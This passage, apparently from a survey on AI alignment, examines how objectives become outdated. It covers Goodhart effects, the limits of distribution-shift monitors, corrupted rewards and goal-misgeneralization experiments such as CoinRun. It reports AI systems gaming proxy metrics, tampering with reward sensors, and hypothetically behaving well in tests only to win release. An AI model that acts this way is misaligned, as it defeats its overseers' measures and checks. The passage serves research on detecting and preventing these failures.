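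In the causal mechanism, the optimiser's own action alters the relationship. A planner may use accurate records of wind speed to choose a site for windmills, but building enough of them slows the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the optimiser understood the original relationship correctly. Sometimes the action affects only the measure, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything more.

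Their other two mechanisms are selection for random error, which makes the highest scores misleading even in a stable environment, and the actions of other agents with their own goals. In all four, optimisation causes the relationship to collapse, so they exclude outside changes such as a new rule or a broken sensor. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists the continued use of a once-useful measure after underlying conditions have changed, and distinguishes it from failures where the measure was badly chosen or encourages cheating.

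One way to separate the effects of the changed environment from those of the system's optimisation is to ask what would have happened if the system had kept behaving exactly as before. Depot scanning would still have inflated the parcel company's score, so that part of the problem came from outside the system. But deliveries fell from 945 to 800 only after the system replanned its routes, so optimisation caused that drop.

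This affects the choice of remedy. Limiting how far the system could depart from its old routes would have saved many of the 145 parcels, but it would not have made a scan indicate a delivery again. In the windmill example, where optimisation causes the whole problem, building fewer windmills could keep the old relationship roughly intact.

### When the agent replaces its model of the world

An objective can also stop fitting when the agent learns something new, even if the environment stays the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined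 objects. Its new model may not contain what its goal refers to, and it can't make plans until someone or some procedure translates the goal.

De Blanc proposes a procedure for translating an agent's goal into a new model of its environment, and tries it on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The procedure looks for a map φ from the new places to the old ones, and another map back, that make the two models' predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. If U is the old goal, the new goal is U(φ(s)), averaged where φ gives probabilities for several old places. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends with the ends and divided the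 middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which seems sensible.

The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, which isn't always enough. Suppose the programmer had wanted the agent at the third of the four places because there was a power socket there. De Blanc's map would give the fourth of the five places full value and the middle one about half. The socket could be at either place, and nothing in the two models shows which. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

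A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those remain defined whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejects this because people care about effects in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in for those effects, which the agent may try to manipulate. The depot example shows another drawback, because "one point per scan" needed no translation when the rule changed, so nobody had to ask whether it still made sense. An agent with a goal about parcels in customers' hands might have been harder to build, but it would have had a reason to distinguish a scan at the depot from a delivery.

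### Good behaviour in testing

Developers usually test a system before they release it, and may hope that good behaviour in tests will continue afterwards. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. They may still be informative if the two barrels are similar, so an argument that good behaviour will not continue after release needs a specific reason to expect a difference.

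The most relevant reason here is that a system may gain new options. In the article's example, an AI system's objective is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well, but with more ability it could give people heroin or stretch their mouths into smiles. Let U be the written objective and V the intended one, with V = 0 for not running the system. The policy with the highest U may have V above zero when chosen from a small set Π₁ but below zero when chosen from a larger set Π₂, even though U is the same function. Theorem 4.2, discussed above, gives a similar result for learned rewards when transition probabilities change.

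Arbital mainly discusses options that a system gains by becoming more intelligent, but a new permission can also give it new options. The depot rule added an easier way to earn the point, which no test under the old rule could have included.

The philosopher John Danaher, whom the article cites, objected that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should establish that a system is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a system could deliberately behave well in tests in order to be released. That reply concerns deceptive systems, but an objective can become outdated without any deception. The dispatch system behaved honestly in every test, yet the tests were uninformative about depot scanning. Danaher's objection still has some force, because developers can test for changes they foresee, such as a closed bridge. Tests miss only the changes nobody thought of, and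 the argument includes no estimate of how common or harmful those are.

### Words that come to cover different things

*The Specification Trap*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, applies a related argument to objectives stated in words. It combines three difficulties. The first two are that data about what people do cannot alone establish what they should value, and that human values conflict in ways no single formula resolves. The third, the only one that depends on change, is that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in future contexts, including those that AI systems create.

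Developers train some language models to follow a written list of principles that contains terms such as "helpful", "harm" and "honest". According to the paper, using these models changes what the terms mean in practice while the text stays the same. The paper mentions two new categories that could result, "manipulated consent" and "synthetic transparency".

For example, suppose a company tells an AI assistant to share users' data only with their consent, and counts a click on "agree" as consent. When the company wrote the rule, most people who clicked had thought about the request, at least briefly. Later the assistant learns which wording and time of day get the most clicks. Users still click "agree" before their data is shared, but many of the clicks no longer reflect a considered choice. Similarly, a company might require an explanation for every decision to make its system transparent.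 If the system learns to write convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its decisions, it meets the requirement without becoming more transparent.

These examples could describe ordinary drift. Let x be the record of a click and y the answer to the question "Was this consent?" Then P(y | x) has changed, and a company could correct its system by collecting new labels from people who know how the assistant obtained the clicks. *The Specification Trap* argues that the categories may need to change as well as the data, which seems right in some cases. Suppose a person clicked willingly after careful manipulation. Two reviewers who can answer only yes or no may agree completely about what happened and still give different answers. More labels of the same kind won't resolve that disagreement, so the company has to decide what its rule should say about such cases. It can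 then collect labels for the new category in the usual way. The need for that decision distinguishes these cases from ordinary drift, and many changes won't require one.

### Could a system reinterpret its own objective?

An intelligent system might notice that a click no longer shows consent and still not correct the rule, because, as the Arbital article argues, knowing what people want is different from trying to bring it about. In the article's story, the AI system understands that its programmers would object to heroin, but it goes on pursuing smiles as its objective defines them and uses that understanding only to avoid alarming the programmers. More accurate beliefs about the world don't correct an objective that never referred to what the programmers meant.

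This reply is strong against a system that only maximises a score, such as the dispatch system, but weaker against one that developers have trained to carry out what people mean by their instructions. If that system learned that couriers now scan at the depot, it would have a reason to stop counting those scans. Whether developers can reliably train systems to do this is an empirical question that the smiles example doesn't resolve.

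Even a system with the right aim may lack the information it needs. De Blanc's agent could aim to do what its programmer intended but have no information about the socket, so it would have to ask. Sometimes the programmer won't have an answer either. If a company wrote its consent rule before anyone had thought about manipulated clicks, it had no intention about them for the system to recover, and somebody would have to make a new decision.

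### Fixed objectives and unrevised ones

*The Specification Trap* argues that regularly revising an AI system's objective helps it keep up with changing conditions but is not enough, because a system that its developers retrain every month still pursues a fixed target between updates. The paper calls a system closed if neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret that objective can change in response to its own operation. It recommends instead a system whose values keep developing through contact with people, though it concedes that critics could call this a placeholder for a solution. Such a system might also develop bad values, and the rules for overseeing it could become outdated.

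The part of the argument about change supports a more modest conclusion. If the mismatch between an objective and the intent grows by d each month, and a revision every T months removes it, the average mismatch is d·T/2, so revising twice as often halves it. An objective fixed for a week in a slowly changing environment may cause very little harm. The paper's other two difficulties would remain after every revision, but they were present before anything changed.

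*The Specification Trap* itself says that current methods work to the extent that developers update them often enough to keep the mismatch tolerable. It also distinguishes tools, for which a correct objective, monitoring and containment are enough, from autonomous systems that have to make judgements about values. The dispatch system is a tool in this sense. The paper also makes the stronger claim that highly capable systems will find and exploit a mismatch faster than developers can revise the objective. In the formula, d would grow with the system's ability, and T could not shrink fast enough to compensate. The paper predicts that closed systems will fail, but it calls this prediction an empirical wager and doesn't measure d for any system.

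The same limitation applies to the other arguments. A corridor with five places or an imagined AI system that pursues smiles can show that a failure is possible and how it would happen, but not how often it happens. Estimating that requires experiments and records of real systems, such as the trading programs involved in the market crash of 2010. Somebody also has to notice that an objective needs revising. At the parcel company, d·T/2 could become large because the manager saw a rising score and had no reason to shorten T.

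## Proofs of what cannot be detected without outside information

A monitor meant to detect an outdated objective works from a record of events, such as a log of scans and routes. If a harmless situation and a harmful one would produce exactly the same record, the monitor cannot distinguish them, because it computes its decision from that record. If it sounds an alarm in 5% of the harmless cases, it also sounds one in 5% of the harmful cases. A better algorithm would not change this, and neither would a longer log if its entries would still be the same in both situations.

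The parcel company's depot rule might save enough time for couriers to deliver their fuller loads, so that 985 of every 1,000 parcels arrive. Or it might save very little, so that only 800 arrive. In both cases, couriers scan 990 of every 1,000 parcels at the depot, and the dispatch system plans the same routes because it plans from the scans. A monitor can tell from the scan times that something changed on the day of the new rule, but not which of the two situations followed.

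Records usually vary from day to day, so the general version of the argument compares probabilities. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the record in the harmless and the harmful situation, and let A be the set of records that trigger the alarm. The total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of records. It follows that

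P₁(A) ≤ P₀(A) + TV(P₀, P₁).

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of records from harmful and harmless cases is 0.1, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate catches at most 15% of harmful cases. Srivastava (2026) derives a related limit in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. When the two kinds of case are equally likely, even the best guess about which kind produced a record is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is one half if the two distributions are identical.

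Some monitors, including those in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* and those by Nguyen and colleagues, have a guaranteed limit on false alarms. This guarantee limits how often they raise an alarm under harmless conditions, but it doesn't ensure that they detect harm. An alarm raised at random on 5% of days would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, without using any information about the system.

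### Tests that rarely include the new conditions

The same reasoning applies to tests before release. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers tested on very few snowy drives and a customer then uses in a snowy region. Two cars could drive identically except in snow, where only one is safe. If a share ε of test drives involve snow, the chance that m independent test drives include none is (1 − ε)^m, and the two cars have the same test record when this happens.

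Let δ be the share of the customer's drives that involve snow, and L the extra loss per snowy drive in the unsafe car, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average losses of the two cars then differ by δL. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the loss from the tests, there is a case in which the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose that one test drive in 1,000 is snowy, the customer always drives in snow, and L is 0.4. After 100 test drives, the minimum error is about 0.09, more than a fifth of L. After 5,000, it is below 0.001, because the tests have almost certainly included some snow. More testing therefore helps with rare conditions, but not with depot scans, for which ε was 0 under the old rule, so the minimum error stays at δL/4 for any number of tests.

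### Changed inputs and changed answers

For a system that predicts something, a record without labels contains the inputs X but not the right answers Y. The joint distribution of the two at time t is a product:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y | X).

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data over time, uses the standard names for two kinds of change. Virtual drift is a change in P_t(X), the distribution of inputs. Real drift is a change in P_t(Y | X), the relation between an input and its right answer. There is real drift if knowing the date would help someone who already knows the input predict the answer.

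The depot rule caused both kinds of drift. More parcels had a scan, which is virtual drift, and the probability that a scanned parcel had arrived fell from over 99% to about 81%, which is real drift.

Without labels, a monitor has only samples of the inputs, drawn from P_t(X). If the correct answers change but the input distribution doesn't, the samples from before and after the change are statistically indistinguishable, and the monitor can detect the change no better than by random guessing. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out that many methods for detecting "concept drift", a common name for real drift, monitor only the inputs. These methods rely on the inputs changing when the answers do.

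Nguyen and colleagues tested their monitor on a pure case of each kind of change. They first changed the right answers in ten datasets and left the inputs alone, and the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of changed from unchanged batches. On nine of the datasets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. On one of these, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 98.2 points, but the score was 0.56 with or without the change. On the tenth dataset, which was about forest cover, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the researchers' sampling had accidentally altered the inputs slightly.

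They then changed how common each answer was, which altered the mix of inputs but barely affected accuracy. This time the score was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets. So the monitor usually detected the change that did little harm and missed the one that ruined the model. Each result comes from only two runs, but the mathematics already implies the failure to detect changed answers. The experiment doesn't show how often answers change in practice while inputs stay exactly the same.

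Often the inputs do change, but the change is hard to interpret. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, give the example of a web shop whose model predicts which customers will leave, based on their age and recent page visits. The shop advertises to young people, so its customers' ages change, but the model remains accurate. Then a competitor's advertising draws young customers away. Their page visits change, and the model's predictions go wrong. A monitor that reports only input drift cannot distinguish these two cases.

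This limit is weaker than the one for identical records, because the two events affect different columns of the data. Someone who had heard about the competitor's campaign could work out which drift mattered, but that knowledge would come from outside the monitor. Engineers watch inputs anyway, because events that change the right answers often change the inputs too, but this produces many false alarms.

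### Two explanations for the same data

A company might estimate its model's accuracy on the new data directly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ask whether this is possible under very favourable conditions. They assume perfect knowledge of the distribution of old inputs and answers, P_old(x, y), and of new inputs, P_new(x), but not of how answers depend on inputs in the new data, P_new(y | x).

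Their Proposition 1 is that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible P_new(y | x). If only one is left, the accuracy follows by calculation. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, q and q′, remain for a yes-or-no question. Take a classifier that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under q than under q′, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. Its error rate under q is higher than its error rate under q′ by

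Σ P_new(x) · |q(yes | x) − q′(yes | x)|, summing over x,

which is greater than zero. Both candidates fit everything the company knows, so no method can work out which error rate is the true one. Corollary 1 follows: no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. Their example uses overlapping bell curves, but parcels can illustrate the same point.

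Suppose the company has a machine that shakes suspect parcels and classifies the ones that rattle as damaged. Half of the suspect parcels used to be damaged. 60% of the damaged parcels and 10% of the intact ones rattled, so 35% rattled overall and the machine was right 75% of the time. Now 50% of the suspect parcels rattle. Rougher handling may be damaging more parcels, which would be label shift. Or the staff may have started picking out rattling parcels for the machine, which would be covariate shift.

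| | Before | More breakages | More rattling parcels picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels that rattle | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Parcels that are damaged | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Rattling parcels that are damaged | 86% | 96% | 86% |
| Silent parcels that are intact | 69% | 36% | 69% |
| Machine's accuracy | 75% | 66% | 77% |

The machine records only whether each parcel rattles, and that record is the same in the last two columns, so the company can't tell whether accuracy has risen or fallen, or by how much.

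The two assumptions can lead to the same error rate for some classifiers, although Garg and colleagues write that the rates differ for every classifier in their example. If 90% of damaged parcels and 10% of intact ones had rattled, the machine would have been right 90% of the time under either explanation. So we can sometimes be certain of a particular classifier's accuracy without being certain of the relation. The proposition allows for such cases, because it only rules out a method that works for every classifier.

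Leest and colleagues saw the same pattern in their music-service simulation, where each estimation method was accurate only for the cause it assumed. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator that does well on many standard tests, but they accept that it must fail on some shifts.

### From right answers to objectives

For a classifier, somebody has already decided what counts as a right answer, and the monitor only lacks the answers. When an objective may be outdated, what should count as a right answer is also in doubt. Proposition 1 doesn't cover that case, but the argument from identical records does.

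*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the robot the maximum reward. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change and then applies the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way.

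If the agent collects a true total of 70 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 30 in the mirror world. The two totals add up to 100 for any policy, so every policy has the same average over the pair. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy for that world is at least half the largest possible shortfall. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be the faulty one.

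A mirror world is far-fetched. For the parcel company, every good outcome would have to be secretly bad, and the manager can safely dismiss that. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. But ruling out the strangest worlds isn't always enough. Everitt and colleagues also construct cases in which only a few states can have faulty rewards and the agent can move around freely. In some of these, an agent that tries to infer the true reward still does almost as badly as possible, and so does an agent that simply maximises the observed reward.

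The depot case requires only two plausible accounts of what the company wants, scans or arrivals, and no mirror world. Under the old rule almost every scan was an arrival, so nearly all the old records fit both accounts. The accounts disagree about depot scans, which had never happened. A monitor that has only the old records and the written objective cannot determine which account is right.

Better information about the environment doesn't necessarily help. Suppose cameras at the depot count 190 scanned parcels coming back every evening. The monitor now has good evidence that the dynamics have changed, and may even be able to calculate the new probabilities exactly. As in the example of the two routes, exact probabilities don't help, because the written objective has no penalty for a returned parcel and the change still counts as an improvement.

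The missing information in this case is easy to get, because the manager knows that customers should receive their parcels. The company just did not give that information to the monitor. Cases like the manipulated clicks are harder, because nobody has yet decided what the rule should cover.

### What the proofs leave open

Each of these results depends on what the monitor has to work with, and a company can change that.

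The company can make an assumption about the shift. If it knows that rougher handling is the only change, it can solve 0.6d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.5 for the share d of damaged parcels, get 80%, and calculate an accuracy of 66%. This works only because damaged and intact parcels rattle at different rates. The corresponding calculation for covariate shift requires that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data. Unlabelled records can sometimes refute an assumption. If 70% of parcels rattled, label shift alone could not explain this, because only 60% would rattle even if every parcel were damaged. At 50%, the records fit both label shift and covariate shift, so the company needs other information to choose between them.

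A few labels can be enough to detect the problem. Suppose that each day the company phones the customers for 20 randomly chosen parcels that were scanned as delivered, and raises an alarm if two or more haven't arrived. Before the depot rule, about 0.5% of scanned parcels were missing, so the alarm would have sounded on roughly one day in 200. If only 800 parcels arrive after the rule, 19% of scanned parcels are missing, and the alarm sounds on about 92% of days. No analysis of the scans alone could distinguish the two situations. The calls work because someone has decided to ask about arrivals. Asking whether the tracking page showed "delivered" would not reveal the missing parcels, however many customers the staff called.

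Pham and colleagues designed a detector called CDSeer to try to reduce the number of labels needed. Experts label a small sample of recent cases, a second model learns from them, and CDSeer raises an alarm when the second model and the deployed one disagree too often. On a dataset at the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 57.1% better than an earlier detector's, and it used 99% fewer labels. This result comes from one dataset, and the number of labels a company needs will depend on how large and how concentrated the errors are.

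Everitt and colleagues prove when outside observations are enough for an agent to learn the true reward. Their result assumes that the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, for example from a supervisor's comments, and that at most q states give faulty observations. The agent can then learn every reward if it can observe each one either from a state it knows to be reliable or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, observations from three states are enough, because at least two must be correct and the agent can accept the value that the majority give.

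This works only if the limit q holds. If the parcel company compares the tracking page, the customer's app and the manager's dashboard, and all three display the same scan, one new rule makes them all wrong together. They still agree, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

Harm may also affect a record that nobody created to detect it. If 985 parcels arrive, about five scanned parcels come back to the depot each evening, and if 800 arrive, about 190 do. A count of returned parcels would therefore distinguish the two situations almost perfectly, even though the scan log cannot. Complaints might also work, but less reliably, because they also rise when the company gains customers. The identical-records argument applies only to a particular set of records, so it may no longer hold once another record is added. But somebody still has to tell the monitor that a rise in returned parcels is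 bad, because the written objective doesn't mention them.

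## Experiments with game-playing agents in altered levels

The proofs about learned rewards show that the same training data can fit several goals, but they don't show which goal a trained system will pursue. To study this, researchers train agents to play simple video games in levels where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then alter the levels so that the goals lead to different behaviour. The reward function stays the same and still correctly describes what the researchers want. These experiments therefore mostly concern wrong learned goals, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, rather than outdated objectives.

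### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstration, using a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one route.

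The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned a goal such as "move right" or "go to the wall", both of which had always led to the coin. To find out which, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right.

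The agent also has a component called a critic, which learns to predict future reward and guides the training. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. A monitor that relied on these predictions would not have detected a problem when the agent ran past the coin. Comparing the predictions with the points the agent earned would have revealed the problem.

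Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in different shares of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed. The agent trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by accident.

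An agent can learn a wrong goal that matches the right one only imperfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

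### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

An agent with a low score in a new level may simply have lost its skills. To separate this from goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule d without any aim:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

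p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the weight that each possible reward function or rule has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ).

The researchers checked this definition on a 20 × 20 grid. A path straight to the goal's old position was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the check shows that the definition can work, but not that anyone can apply it to a large system. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

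*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low reward" undefined. Shah and colleagues' definition, described earlier, also excludes agents that pursue the wrong goal only because they can no longer achieve the right one.

### Following the wrong guide

The agent that keeps following its partner, mentioned earlier, has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode and it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the right order, but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order.

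Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, and its total reward kept falling further below zero, far worse than that of an agent that moved at random. Unlike the agents in most of these experiments, this one was not designed to fail in this way.

The agent's input included its past rewards, so it could in principle have responded to the penalties by leaving the bot and looking for the right order itself. But following the expert had never led to a wrong sphere in training, so the agent had never had to learn that a penalty was a reason to stop.

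Shah and colleagues classify this as a wrong learned goal, "follow the partner". Alternatively, the agent could still have had the goal of visiting the right spheres, but used a broken strategy that assumed its partner knew the order. It carried on despite the penalties, which favours the first explanation, but an agent that had never learned what penalties implied about its partner would behave the same way. The written score dropped sharply in either case.

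A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is also hard to classify. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward. As its skill grew, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as chopping as fast as possible, though this could also be a strategy that relied on trees growing back. Because the agent was still learning from its reward, it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

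### Training on the levels that matter

Adding varied levels works well if developers know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the levels that would expose a wrong goal, which they call a proxy goal, are present in training but very rare. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true score. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β after release.

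Standard training maximizes the average score over the training levels. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy, which loses more than βC on average after release. For example, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce an agent that ignores the true goal completely.

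The alternative uses regret, which is the gap between a policy's score in a level θ and the best possible score there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), taking the maximum over all policies π′.

Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret in any level. If the policy's input identifies the level, the ideal policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, however rare the level was in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy's average score stays within ε of the best possible after any change in how often levels appear, as long as the training program can choose those levels.

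In practice, a second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. One, called PLR, stores the highest-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. Both require the best possible score in a level, which the researchers either estimated from the agent's own best result there or calculated exactly with an algorithm that solves the maze.

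They tried these methods in three maze games, where distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Find the cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where standard training failed |
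| Open chests with keys | Collect too many keys | About 10% | Depended on how the researchers obtained the best score |

ACCEL with exact best scores did well in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. When it used estimated best scores, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so its own best result was a poor estimate of the best possible score, and the program underestimated the agent's regret.

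This weakness matters outside small mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the best policy, so developers have to use substitutes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for better substitutes.

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels in most runs were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. The agent can learn nothing from such levels, and their regret is zero because no policy could do better. Longer training was no substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did less to prevent the failure than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

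The regret-based methods also failed when training included no distinguishing levels, unless the program could create them. ACCEL still succeeded when the researchers allowed it to move the cheese. So somebody still has to decide which features of a level can change. The parcel company could use this method for its tower blocks if its simulator could generate tall buildings with slow lifts.

Regret-based training would not help with the depot rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, though they acknowledge that it may not be in practice. If the simulator generated a depot where couriers could scan parcels early, the program would calculate regret from the scans. A dispatch system that overfilled the vans would have zero regret, and one that delivered more parcels but collected fewer scans would have some, so the training would push the system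 towards overfilling the vans.

### Predicting the learned goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue in new levels. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then gave every agent a choice between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, and assigned each object a single score per agent. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

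Agents often kept their goals from the first stage through the second, even when those goals were no longer useful. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's predictive model worked for two-stage agents even when fitted only to one-stage agents, but they tested it on one kind of network in one kind of maze.

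Another way to predict failures is to inspect the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a human-readable decision tree. During training, the goal and some lava were always in the same places, and the tree showed before any test that the agent had learned only that layout. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, which looks more like a loss of skill than a wrong goal.

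### Could the agents have known?

The CoinRun agent arguably did nothing wrong. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no information about which one the researchers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

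The objection is right about the original CoinRun experiment, which shows the agent's inductive bias rather than a failure to use evidence. It is weaker for experiments in which the agent did have evidence. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training they had earned reward for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' standard agents also had some evidence whenever α was above zero, and the agent with the wrong guide received penalties while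 following it.

An agent that couldn't have inferred the intended goal from its training may be less to blame for its behaviour, but the behaviour is no less harmful. Such an agent needs more information, either from additional training levels or from asking someone. Researchers have had a CoinRun agent ask a mentor, for example.

### From small games to larger systems

In small games, researchers can change one feature at a time and know exactly what they rewarded, so they can show that an agent trained with a correct reward may still not learn the intended goal. These experiments cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and that these examples are therefore weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

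The percentage of distinguishing levels needed in training also depends on the setup. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make the dish easier to learn about than the cheese. When they included it only once, even standard training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't show how much variety a larger system needs.

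A similar failure can occur in a much larger system. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. In these examples, the model asked for each value before answering. When a problem had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering, although it had been instructed to answer once all the values were known.

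In larger systems it can also be hard to tell whether the system learned the wrong goal or was trained with a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, which would be a wrong learned goal. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would make the reward faulty. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct.

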